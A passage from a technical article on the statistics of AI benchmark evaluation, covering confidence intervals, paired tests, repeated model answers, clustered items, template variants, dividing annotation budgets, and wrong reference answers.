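A strong prior can overwhelm the data. Suppose a team uses Beta(100, 20), centred on 83%, as its prior because its earlier models scored about that well. Its new model gets 12 out of 20 items right. The updated distribution is Beta(112, 28), with an average of 80% and a 95% interval of about 73% to 86%, which excludes the measured 60%. With a uniform prior, the interval would be 38% to 78%. The narrower interval mostly reflects the old models' scores, so it is a poor way to report a test of the new one.

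Bowyer and colleagues also checked what happens when the uniform prior is wrong. They generated true accuracies clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%, but calculated intervals as if all accuracies were equally likely. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small sets, but this problem faded quickly as N grew. An interval that is too wide is usually safer than one that is too narrow, so a uniform prior is a reasonable default for a published score. A team with good reasons for a different prior can report both results.

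### An exact paired test on 30 items

Comparing two models requires a different calculation, because both answer the same items. Suppose that on 30 items, model A alone is right on 6, model B alone is right on 1, and they agree on the other 23. A leads by 5 items, or 17 percentage points.

The exact version of McNemar's test treats the 7 disagreements as fair coin tosses. Of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences, 7 give A exactly six wins and 1 gives A all seven, so the probability of a result at least this favourable to A is 8/128, or 6.25%. Doubling it to allow for an equally large lead for B gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125, so the 17-point lead on 30 items is not significant at the 5% level.

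The normal approximation gives a different answer. Miller's formula for paired differences gives a standard error of 8.4 points and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 33.2 points, which just excludes zero. Replacing 1.96 with 2.045, the value from Student's t-distribution for 30 observations, widens the interval to about −0.5 to 33.9. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on this choice, so the result is too fragile to publish as a win for A.

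The exact test misses too many real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.125 to 0.070. They calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, and the mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the mid-p test needed 43 pairs on average, compared with 49 for the exact test.

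Saving those six items is worthwhile when each one is expensive. But the mid-p test has no general guarantee. A benchmark's makers should choose between the two tests in advance, because an analyst who picks one after seeing the results will produce extra false alarms.

A Bayesian analysis of the same results can seem more favourable to A. With a uniform prior on A's share of the disagreements, the probability that A is better is 96%. But this prior makes a huge advantage for one model as plausible as near-equality, which is often unrealistic for two versions of the same model.

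Readers sometimes compare the two models' separate intervals instead. *Don't Pass@k* advises declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, this rule requires a gap of 3.9 times the standard error of either score, while an ordinary test requires only 2.8 times. It also loses the benefit of pairing.

### When the normal approximation is good enough

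Miller recommends the usual standard error for benchmarks with many questions and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. Bowyer and colleagues advise against intervals based on that standard error when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bowyer and colleagues accept such intervals for thousands of items and Miller wants new benchmarks to have at least 1,000.

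In practice, the disagreement is about benchmarks of intermediate size, such as HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If a model solves 139 of them, the usual interval is 79.3% to 90.3% and the Wilson interval is 78.5% to 89.5%. Few decisions would depend on that difference. If it solves 161, the usual interval is 96.1% to 100.2% and the Wilson interval is 94.8% to 99.4%. The choice of interval therefore depends on the number of wrong answers as well as the number of items.

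Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name an exact benchmark size at which the approximation becomes safe. They argue that no such threshold is needed because the better methods work just as well on large benchmarks. This is convincing for a single right-or-wrong score, since standard software calculates a Wilson interval in one line. Even their slowest Bayesian calculation took 200 milliseconds.

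Miller's approach is easier to extend than the Wilson formula, which covers only a single proportion. Miller's standard error also works for partial credit and paired differences, and it leads to a formula for planning N. The normal approximation is still the practical choice for large sets with fractional scores.

### What a correct interval cannot repair

A correct interval can be too wide to be useful, and changing the formula can't make up for having too few items. With 18 of 20 items correct, the Wilson interval spans 27 points. Anglin uses the Agresti–Coull method to calculate how many items a given precision requires. At 90% accuracy, a 95% interval of ±10 points requires 40 items, ±5 points requires 145 and ±2.5 points requires 562.

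These methods also assume independent items, so groups of related questions need a further correction. None of them can show whether a model succeeded by using the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show this with agents that operate a computer or phone. They recorded a leading model's successful clicks and keystrokes, then wrote a small script that repeats them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, the script scored 71.1% and the model it copied scored 70.6%. On a phone benchmark with varied data, colours and starting screens, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. A Wilson interval around the script's 71.1% would correctly describe its success on fixed tasks, but it wouldn't show that the script can't use a computer.

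## Repeated answers and related items

A team that can't afford more items can still collect more data by having each model answer every item several times, writing several questions about the same passage, translating existing items, or changing the numbers in a maths problem. Each of these usually costs less than writing a new item, but each adds less information because the extra data is related to the data the team already has.

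### What averaging several answers removes

Let pᵢ be a model's chance of success on item i. The variance of its score on a randomly drawn item is the sum of data noise, the first term below, and prediction noise, the second:

total variance = ( variance of pᵢ across items ) + ( average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) )

Suppose the model now answers each item K times and the benchmark averages the results. Luck partly cancels over K independent answers, so the prediction variance falls to 1/K of its size. The data variance stays the same, because a hard item is equally hard in every attempt. With N items, the variance of the benchmark score is:

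( data variance + prediction variance / K ) / N

New items reduce both kinds of noise, while repeated answers reduce only prediction noise. In the earlier example, where chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Collecting two answers per item instead of one removes a third of the total variance, and collecting four removes half, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

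The same reasoning applies to the difference between two models. Miller works through a test of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, again assuming a data variance of 1/9 for the difference and a prediction variance of 1/6 for each model. The table shows the true gap that the test detects 80% of the time, calculated with the earlier sample-size formula. The last column gives the number of items needed to detect the same gap with one answer per item.

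| Answers per item | Detectable true gap | Equivalent items, one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 points | 198 |
| 2 | 10.5 points | 317 |
| 4 | 8.8 points | 453 |
| 10 | 7.6 points | 609 |
| 20 | 7.1 points | 689 |
| unlimited | 6.6 points | 792 |

Miller rounds the values for one and ten answers down to 13.2 and 7.5. Using ten answers per item lowers the detectable gap as much as adding about 400 items would, but the next ten answers are equivalent to only 80 more items. Miller recommends stopping once the prediction variance divided by K is much smaller than the data variance. At ten answers, that quotient is 30% of the data variance, and unlimited further answers would lower the detectable gap by only another 12%, to 6.6 points. To detect smaller gaps, the team has to write new items.

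### Why comparisons gain more than single scores

The variances in real benchmarks may differ from those in that example. Wang measured both kinds of noise on benchmarks that include HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified and MATH500. The MATH500 data include about 1,000 answers per question from each model, which is enough for precise estimates.

In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Pairing cancels the variation in item difficulty that two models share, but not the random variation in each model's answers. Wang suggests that the same items are hard for different models because developers train them on similar data with similar methods.

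On HumanEval, with accuracy near 50%, the gap needed for significance is 11 points. Averaging or pairing alone lowers it to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to 2–4. Getting from 8 points to 2–4 by adding items would take 4 to 16 times as many. With both methods, a true gap would have to be about 3–6 points to be detected 80% of the time.

Wang also compares two training runs that start from the same model, testing versions saved during training ("checkpoints") on SWE-bench Verified. Run B scores higher than run A at every step shown. With one answer per task, the paired gap is 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints increases the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

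That improvement is close to what the variance formula predicts. In these runs, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Five answers per task should therefore cut the total standard error to 47% of the original, which would raise 1.7 to 3.6. The five checkpoints are slightly different models, so the result is evidence about the two training methods rather than about any one checkpoint.

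Repeated runs make a single model's score only slightly more precise. They help much more when two models are compared on the same items, because the difficulty of the items then cancels out. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models five times on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs, pass or fail, on about 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation to average out. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

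Some of that result is specific to the test. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which makes word choice only slightly random, and most of their problems were either easy or nearly impossible for a given model. Repeats would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty. But Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reports a similar pattern on MMLU, where differences between items account for about 80% of the variance. Messing recommends spending money on more items first and trying different prompt wordings once those run out.

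### How many answers to buy

Zhou and colleagues also derive the number of answers per item that gives the most precise score for a fixed budget. The cost is N × (cost of an item + K × cost of an answer). Substituting this into the variance formula and minimising over K gives:

K = √( (prediction variance / data variance) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer) )

In the earlier contract-law example, an item costs $100 to build, and collecting one answer from each of ten models costs $5 in total with automatic grading. At the LeetCode data's typical variance ratio of 0.34, K is 2.6. If lawyers do the grading, the ten answers cost $105 and K falls below 1, so the team should collect one answer per model on each item and spend the rest of the budget on more items. If the aim is to compare models and the variance ratio is 3, as in Miller's example, the best number of answers per model on each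 item is about eight with automatic grading and two with lawyers.

A rough estimate of the best number of answers per item is good enough, because precision changes slowly near the optimum. In one of Zhou and colleagues' calculations, collecting five answers instead of the optimal 16 widened the interval by only 1.3%.

A pilot with two or three answers per item is enough for a rough estimate of the variance ratio. Averages over so few answers still vary by chance, which looks like extra differences in item difficulty. To correct for this, the analyst has to subtract the prediction variance divided by K, the number of answers per item, from the variance of the item averages. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of paired data noise on MATH500 from five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Wang also publishes a table of total and data-only standard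 errors for many benchmarks, so a planner may not need a pilot.

### When the average is the wrong target

Averaging many answers gives a precise estimate of how often a model succeeds on one attempt, but users may be able to do better by taking the most common of many answers. Wang imagines a model that is right 60% of the time on each question and another that is right 90% of the time. With this method, both models approach 100% and the 30-point gap disappears.

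A model with a higher average score can be the worse choice when models can attempt each problem repeatedly. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the others. B averages 50% and A averages 10%. With a reliable way to check answers, such as a proof checker, A would eventually solve every problem, while B would still solve only half.

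These measures differ widely for real agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

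Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 61%, enough repeated answers will make it clear that the second is better, so researchers still have to decide how large a gap matters. Wang's measurements cover only right-or-wrong scores and don't correct for related items, so averaging may help less on tests built from shared passages.

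### Why reruns don't reveal data noise

Reruns use the same items, so the differences between them reflect only prediction noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Training curves have the same weakness, since one run can stay above another at every checkpoint because the chosen items suit it.

GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on the 99 problems in Zhou and colleagues' test. The 95% interval is 4.1 points wide for its performance on those problems, but 18.2 points wide for its performance on similar new ones. Treating all 495 answers as independent gives a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the original problems and too narrow for new ones.

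Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's best and worst runs could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent. This calculation leaves out data noise because it treats the 500 tasks as the whole target. If the data variance of the difference were 1/9, as in Miller's example, 500 tasks could not reliably detect a gap below about 4.2 points, however many times the agents ran. If data noise were as small as in Wang's training runs, nine runs would detect a gap of about 2.2 points. Nine runs may therefore be enough to compare two versions of one agent, but probably not two unrelated agents.

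### Why temperature zero is no cure

A model's answers to the same question vary even at a temperature of zero, where it should always choose the most probable next token. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends on the batch size. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

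One changed word can determine whether an agent solves a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero that produced the same first 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. Across the agents they tested, run-to-run variation was no smaller at temperature zero than at the recommended setting.

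More precise arithmetic can make a model's scores more reproducible. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared.

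But even if a model's answers were perfectly repeatable, its score would still depend on which items were chosen. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The total variance is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature zero all of it comes from the choice of questions. At the original temperature, averaging repeated answers to each question could have reduced it to 1/12.

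Wang found this kind of shift in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same. Someone who reran the test at the lower temperature would see more stable scores and might wrongly conclude that the benchmark had become more precise.

Changing the temperature can also change how well the model performs. With one agent program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Evaluators should therefore use the temperature at which people will use the model, and average the scores of several answers to each item if they need less noise. On multiple-choice tests that don't require written reasoning, they can instead score the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

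### Questions that share a passage or subject

Five questions about one contract are less informative than questions about five contracts, because a model that misreads the contract may get all five wrong. A group of related items like this is a cluster. The clustered standard error allows for the relationship by adding a term for pairs of items in the same cluster:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/N²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

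The sum covers every pair of different items i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders, where sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. If a model tends to get whole clusters right or wrong together, most products are positive and the standard error grows. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

For clusters of equal size m, the correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Suppose the contract-law team writes its 300 items as five questions on each of 60 contracts, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 300 items give about as much precision as 136 independent ones. At 70% correct, the 95% interval widens from ±5.2 points to ±7.7.

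Miller calculated both standard errors for real models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
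| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

Related items vary in how much information they add. On RACE-H, an extra question about a passage adds almost as much information as a question about a new passage. The 2,250 translations in MGSM add about as much as 460 new problems, or roughly a fifth of a problem each. A benchmark's makers can't tell from the format alone how much the correction will matter, so they should calculate it.

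When two models answer the same items, the correction applies to the differences between their scores. Kotawala did this for the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters. With the correction, the benchmark was too small to reliably separate six of the nine neighbouring pairs, compared with four without it.

The clusters contain about 859 questions each, so even a small correlation can have a large effect. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, and without clustering 432 questions would be enough to detect that gap. But the lead came mostly from particular subjects, and the resulting correlation of 0.036 gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the required number of questions to 13,621. The calculation keeps the size of each cluster fixed, so this means about 16 subjects of the same size. Adding questions to the existing 14 subjects would help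 much less.

The result depends on how the analyst groups the questions. When Kotawala split every subject in half, five pairs were unresolved; with random groups, the number returned to four. Grouping questions by difficulty left all nine pairs unresolved, but this is weak evidence because the difficulty ratings came from the same ten models' scores and nobody had selected the questions in those groups. The subject correction is appropriate for a claim about academic questions in general, but it is too severe for a claim about an average over these 14 subjects, because the subjects are then fixed.

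### Templates and generated variants

Software can generate new maths problems from a template, an existing problem in which the names and numbers can change. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) built 100 templates from GSM8K problems in each of 15 languages and generated 20 variants of each, 30,000 items in total. A model tested in one language therefore answers 2,000 questions based on only 100 underlying problems.

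The researchers resampled the templates to see how a smaller test would have performed:

| Templates | Rank correlation with all 100 | Standard error of one model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 0.98 | 5.1 points |
| 50 | 0.99 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 1 by construction | 2.3 points |

With all 100 templates, the 95% interval for a score is about ±4.5 points. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give an interval of at most ±2.2 points. Halving the standard error would take about 400 templates.

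The ranking stabilizes much earlier because all the models are tested on the same templates, so an unusually hard selection lowers every score without changing the order much. The models also vary greatly in size, which makes many of them easy to rank. The full set used for comparison includes the selected templates, so 0.96 overstates how well a ranking from ten templates would match one from new problems. Ten templates may be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are too few to establish a small gap between two similar models.

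Using 20 variants of each of 100 original problems reduces the standard error from 3.35 points to 2.29. Without variants, that would take about 213 original problems. More variants would help little, because differences between templates already account for 93% of the remaining variance. Going from 10 to 20 variants reduces the standard error by only 3%, and unlimited variants would reduce it by another 3.4% at most, which would match the precision of about 230 original problems without variants. Some of this gain might also come from asking the original question several times, because the calculation doesn't separate the effect of new numbers from random variation in the model's answers.

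Another advantage of variants is that a model can't answer them by remembering the published solution. Across 705 combinations of model and language, accuracy was 3.1 points lower on the variants than on the original GSM8K questions. Memorised answers could explain part of that gap, but changing the numbers can also make a problem harder.

Translations need human checking. For Icelandic, Enevoldsen and colleagues compared unchecked machine translations with versions that native speakers had corrected, and could not show that the models' average scores on the two versions were within 1 point of each other. Generating a thousand items from a faulty translation would repeat the fault.

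Results in other languages can replace some testing in a new one. The researchers used a model's scores in 14 languages and the characteristics of a 15th to predict the model's score in the 15th, with an average error of 6.0 points. Adding results from ten templates in the new language cut the error to 4.2 points, but adding results from only one raised it to 8.4, presumably because a single problem gives a noisy estimate.

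The limit on variants comes partly from this generator, which changes names, numbers and surface details but keeps the solution steps the same. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that additional variants would be more useful if the generator also changed the problem's structure. Someone would then have to check that each new structure has a clear question and a correct answer, which would bring back some of the annotation cost that templates were meant to avoid.

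## Dividing an annotation budget between items and annotators

A benchmark team can spend leftover budget on a new item or on another annotation of an existing one. Another annotation is cheaper because the item is already written, but it improves only that item. The better choice depends on the cost of each and on how much annotators disagree, and several recent studies suggest that it also depends on what the team wants to measure.

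### The classical formula

Suppose annotators grade a model's answers and the benchmark score is the average grade. As with repeated model answers, averaging K independent grades on each of N items reduces the variation between annotators but not the variation between items:

variance of the score = ( item variance + annotator variance / K ) / N

A budget B pays for N = B / (item cost + K × label cost) items. After substituting this for N and multiplying out, only two terms depend on K. One is K × label cost × item variance, which grows with K, and the other is item cost × annotator variance / K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so the best number of annotators is:

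K = √( (item cost × annotator variance) / (label cost × item variance) )

The rule for repeated model answers has the same form. *Reliability and Identifiability in Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to the standard theory of two-stage sampling, in which the planner estimates the variances from a small pilot. Since K must be a whole number, the planner compares the two whole numbers nearest the value the rule gives.

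Suppose an item costs $100 before anyone labels it and each label costs $20. If the annotator and item variances are equal, K is √5, or about 2. If the annotator variance is four times the item variance, K is √20, or between 4 and 5. In the contract-law example, the $100 includes one lawyer's answer, which lowers these values to exactly 2 and 4. The table shows the effect of choosing a different K on a $30,000 budget.

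| Annotators per item | Items | Excess standard error, equal variances | Excess standard error, annotators vary four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 7% | 29% |
| 2 | 214 | none | 8% |
| 3 | 187 | 1% | 2% |
| 5 | 150 | 7% | none |
| 10 | 100 | 25% | 8% |

Three annotators per item is close to the best choice in both cases, so a team without a pilot could reasonably start there.

When a team labels existing news articles or social media comments, each item costs almost nothing, so the formula gives a K close to zero, which in practice means one label per item. The formula therefore can't explain why some studies recommend dozens of annotators for social media comments.

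### One label per item for choosing between models

Annotators who supply reference answers instead of grades sometimes make mistakes. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) analyses yes-or-no questions where each annotator is right with probability q, which is above one half. When two models disagree on such a question, one must be right, and a wrong label credits the other. If labelling errors are unrelated to the models, the measured gap is on average (2q − 1) times the true gap. With q at 80%, a true lead of 5 points shrinks to 3, but the better model is still ahead on average.

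A majority vote of three such annotators is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap by 32%, to 4 points. But if labels are the only cost, the team can afford only a third as many items, which increases the standard error by 73%. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better model. They also ran a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings, and single labels were consistently best.

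The proof has exceptions, including when label errors systematically favour the worse model and when items are expensive to obtain, as they are for most expert benchmarks. If each item costs $100 and each label costs $20, three labels per item are better than one whenever annotators are right less than about 92% of the time.

Evidence from real ratings also supports rating more items when the aim is to rank systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems. Three translators rated every translation. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another.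 For the same number of ratings, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

The translators often disagreed about how to rank the systems on a single document. The rank correlation between two translators' orderings averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese on individual documents, but was 0.69 and 0.85 over all the documents both rated. Much of the disagreement averaged out across documents, so paying to resolve it on each one would have been wasteful.

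Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability in English–German compared with unrestricted assignment, at no extra cost. This is another use of pairing, since a strict translator then lowers every system's score on that document rather than only some systems' scores.

These translators were trained professionals, and Riley and colleagues warn that the advice may not apply to less expert annotators. It also applies only to rankings, because if all the translators are too lenient, the order of the systems can be right even though every score is too high.

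A team that only needs to identify the best models can also give them more of the grading budget. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first grades every model on a few items, then chooses which model to grade next with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With four models, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, from first place to last. In simulations on translation data, this ranked the top systems better than dividing the grading equally. The weaker models' scores become less precise, so the method doesn't suit a benchmark meant to give every model an accurate score.

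### Why other studies recommend many annotators

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) simulated labelling for five datasets and found that, for every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one metric, usually with more than 10 annotators per item.

Their simulator gives each item its own probabilities for the possible labels, drawn from a distribution fitted to real data. The annotators and model A both answer according to these probabilities, so A imitates the annotators perfectly. Model B answers according to a mixture of 70% these probabilities and 30% random noise. The researchers looked for the smallest total number of labels, N × K, at which A's advantage was significant. The table gives that total for two metrics, with the K that produced the lowest p-value.

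| Labels being simulated | Matching the majority answer | Matching the distribution of answers | Items implied by the distribution result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 | 8 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 | 6 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 | 7 |
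| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 | 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 | 1 |

When the metric used the majority answer, one or two annotators per item worked best in four of the five cases, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. Large numbers of annotators helped when the metric compared whole distributions. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), which summarizes the work, draws the same distinction. It also says that the usual one to five annotators are often not enough, but the simulations support this much more strongly for distributions than for majority answers.

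Measuring how well a model predicts the distribution of opinions takes more labels per item than measuring whether it matches the majority. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set toxic. Model X predicts 60% for every comment and model Y predicts 100%. X is exactly right, but a majority vote can't distinguish them because both call every comment toxic. A finer measure is the average distance between each prediction and the share of annotators who chose "toxic". With one annotator per comment, that share is always 0% or 100%, so X's average distance is 48 points and Y's is 40. Y wrongly scores better, and adding comments would only make that result more certain. With two annotators per comment, X's distance falls to 29 points, and with ten it falls to 12, while Y's stays at 40.

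Part of the problem is the choice of metric. If we square each distance before averaging, X scores 0.24 and Y scores 0.40 with a single annotator per comment, which ranks the models correctly. A team whose models output probabilities can therefore compare how well they predict the spread of opinion without buying dozens of labels per item. The team still needs many labels per item to describe how opinion divides on a particular item.

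Some evidence supports spreading labels across more items even when the range of opinion matters. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) uses some annotators' votes on emotion labels to predict how a whole panel votes. In one dataset, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error (log loss) by 0.583, and the second by only 0.221. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14.

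*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied numerical ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. Its main metric was the absolute difference between a model's average rating of an item and the annotators' average. For a fixed total number of ratings, results kept improving up to about 100 ratings per item. With 1,000 items, significance required at least 25 annotators per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

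The same study found the opposite for a metric that only counts how often each model is closer to the annotators, which worked better with more items and fewer ratings per item. A small change in an item's average rating always changes the absolute difference but often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings do less to stabilise the count.

### How far the simulations can be trusted

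The simulations give stronger evidence that the metric matters than they give for any particular number of annotators, because the simulated models differ from real ones. In both studies, model A imitates the annotators almost perfectly, and model B is the same model with added noise. Real models make systematic mistakes, and two real models often fail on different items.

For each item, K is both the number of annotators and the number of answers the simulated models give, so some of the benefit of a larger K comes from averaging out the models' own randomness. A team can usually get that part of the benefit by collecting repeated model answers, without hiring more annotators.

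Planners should also be cautious about the numbers of items in the table above. Eight comments can't represent the variety of social media, and the last row's result rests on a single tweet. In the distribution fitted for that question, all tweets divide opinion in almost the same way, with each answer's share varying by less than half a percentage point from tweet to tweet. When items are this similar, there is little reason to annotate more than one. The original data had only five labels per tweet, too few to show whether this similarity is realistic. Homan and colleagues likewise had to assume the shape of the ratings within each item. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to check their results by collecting new labels.

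Both simulators also treat labels on different items as independent, although one annotator usually labels many items. A strict annotator is strict on all of them. If the same K annotators grade all N items, the variance of a model's score becomes:

item variance / N + variance in strictness / K + remaining noise / (N × K)

Adding items doesn't shrink the middle term. If annotators' strictness has a standard deviation of 6 points and three annotators do all the grading, differences in strictness contribute 3.5 points to the standard error whether the benchmark has 100 items or 10,000.

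In a follow-up study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tracking annotators across items. They resampled real labels instead of drawing them from a fitted distribution. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled every comment in a batch of 20. Separating the two models on accuracy took 500 labels when the researchers resampled annotators separately for each comment, but 2,500 when they resampled whole batches. The number of labels needed also rose fivefold for three other metrics, including recall, and doubled for mean absolute error.

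The experiments covered only a few budget sizes, with none between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase for accuracy could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. The best number of annotators per item stayed at 1 for accuracy but rose from 9 to 20 for mean absolute error.

The follow-up also suggests that 1,000 labels are enough only when the models differ widely. When model B had 20% noise instead of 30%, the number of labels needed on the toxicity data rose from 2,500 to 5,000 for accuracy and from 1,000 to 2,500 for mean absolute error. On the chatbot-safety data, where every annotator had labelled every conversation, even the largest budget tested, 50,000 labels, was not enough for accuracy at that noise level.

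Benchmark makers can make this analysis possible at almost no cost by publishing every label with an anonymous annotator number. Many datasets contain only the majority answer, so readers can't tell how much the annotators disagreed or which ones did.

### Wrong reference answers

Adding items doesn't correct wrong reference answers. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model that is truly right 90% of the time never matches a wrong one. Its expected score is 81%. Going from 100 items to 10,000 narrows the 95% interval from about ±8 points to ±0.8, but the interval is still centered around 81%, 9 points below the model's true accuracy.

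One question in Spider 2.0-Snow, a test of writing database queries, asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The reference query swaps the two numbers and so looks up a different place, which means a model that gets the order right is marked wrong. In BIRD, a similar test, the reference query for a question about pupils in grades 1 to 12 also counts kindergarten.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of the 121 Spider items with public answers (62.8%). An AI agent flagged suspicious items, and human experts made the final decisions. Jin and Zhu define errors broadly, including ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries.

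They also corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD items, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 agents. One agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Two others fell nine places. The ranking on the 100 items before correction had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534 items, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the same 100 items after correction.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since 100 items can't reliably rank 16 agents with similar scores. Some also came from clearer questions. Of the 26 items that CHESS gained, 14 had a revised question or hint as well as a changed reference query, and the other 12 had only a changed reference query.

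The hardest general benchmarks also have this problem. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain because experts disagreed or the expertise was missing. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose original question or answer was wrong. Models helped check the answers and propose repairs, which could have moved some answers towards the models' own outputs, although human experts made the final decisions.

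Hard benchmarks are especially likely to contain errors because their makers often keep the questions that models fail. Suppose 5% of candidate items have wrong answers, and a strong model fails 10% of the sound items and 95% of the faulty ones. If the makers keep only the items the model fails, a third of the items in the finished benchmark are faulty. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) documents this effect in image benchmarks.

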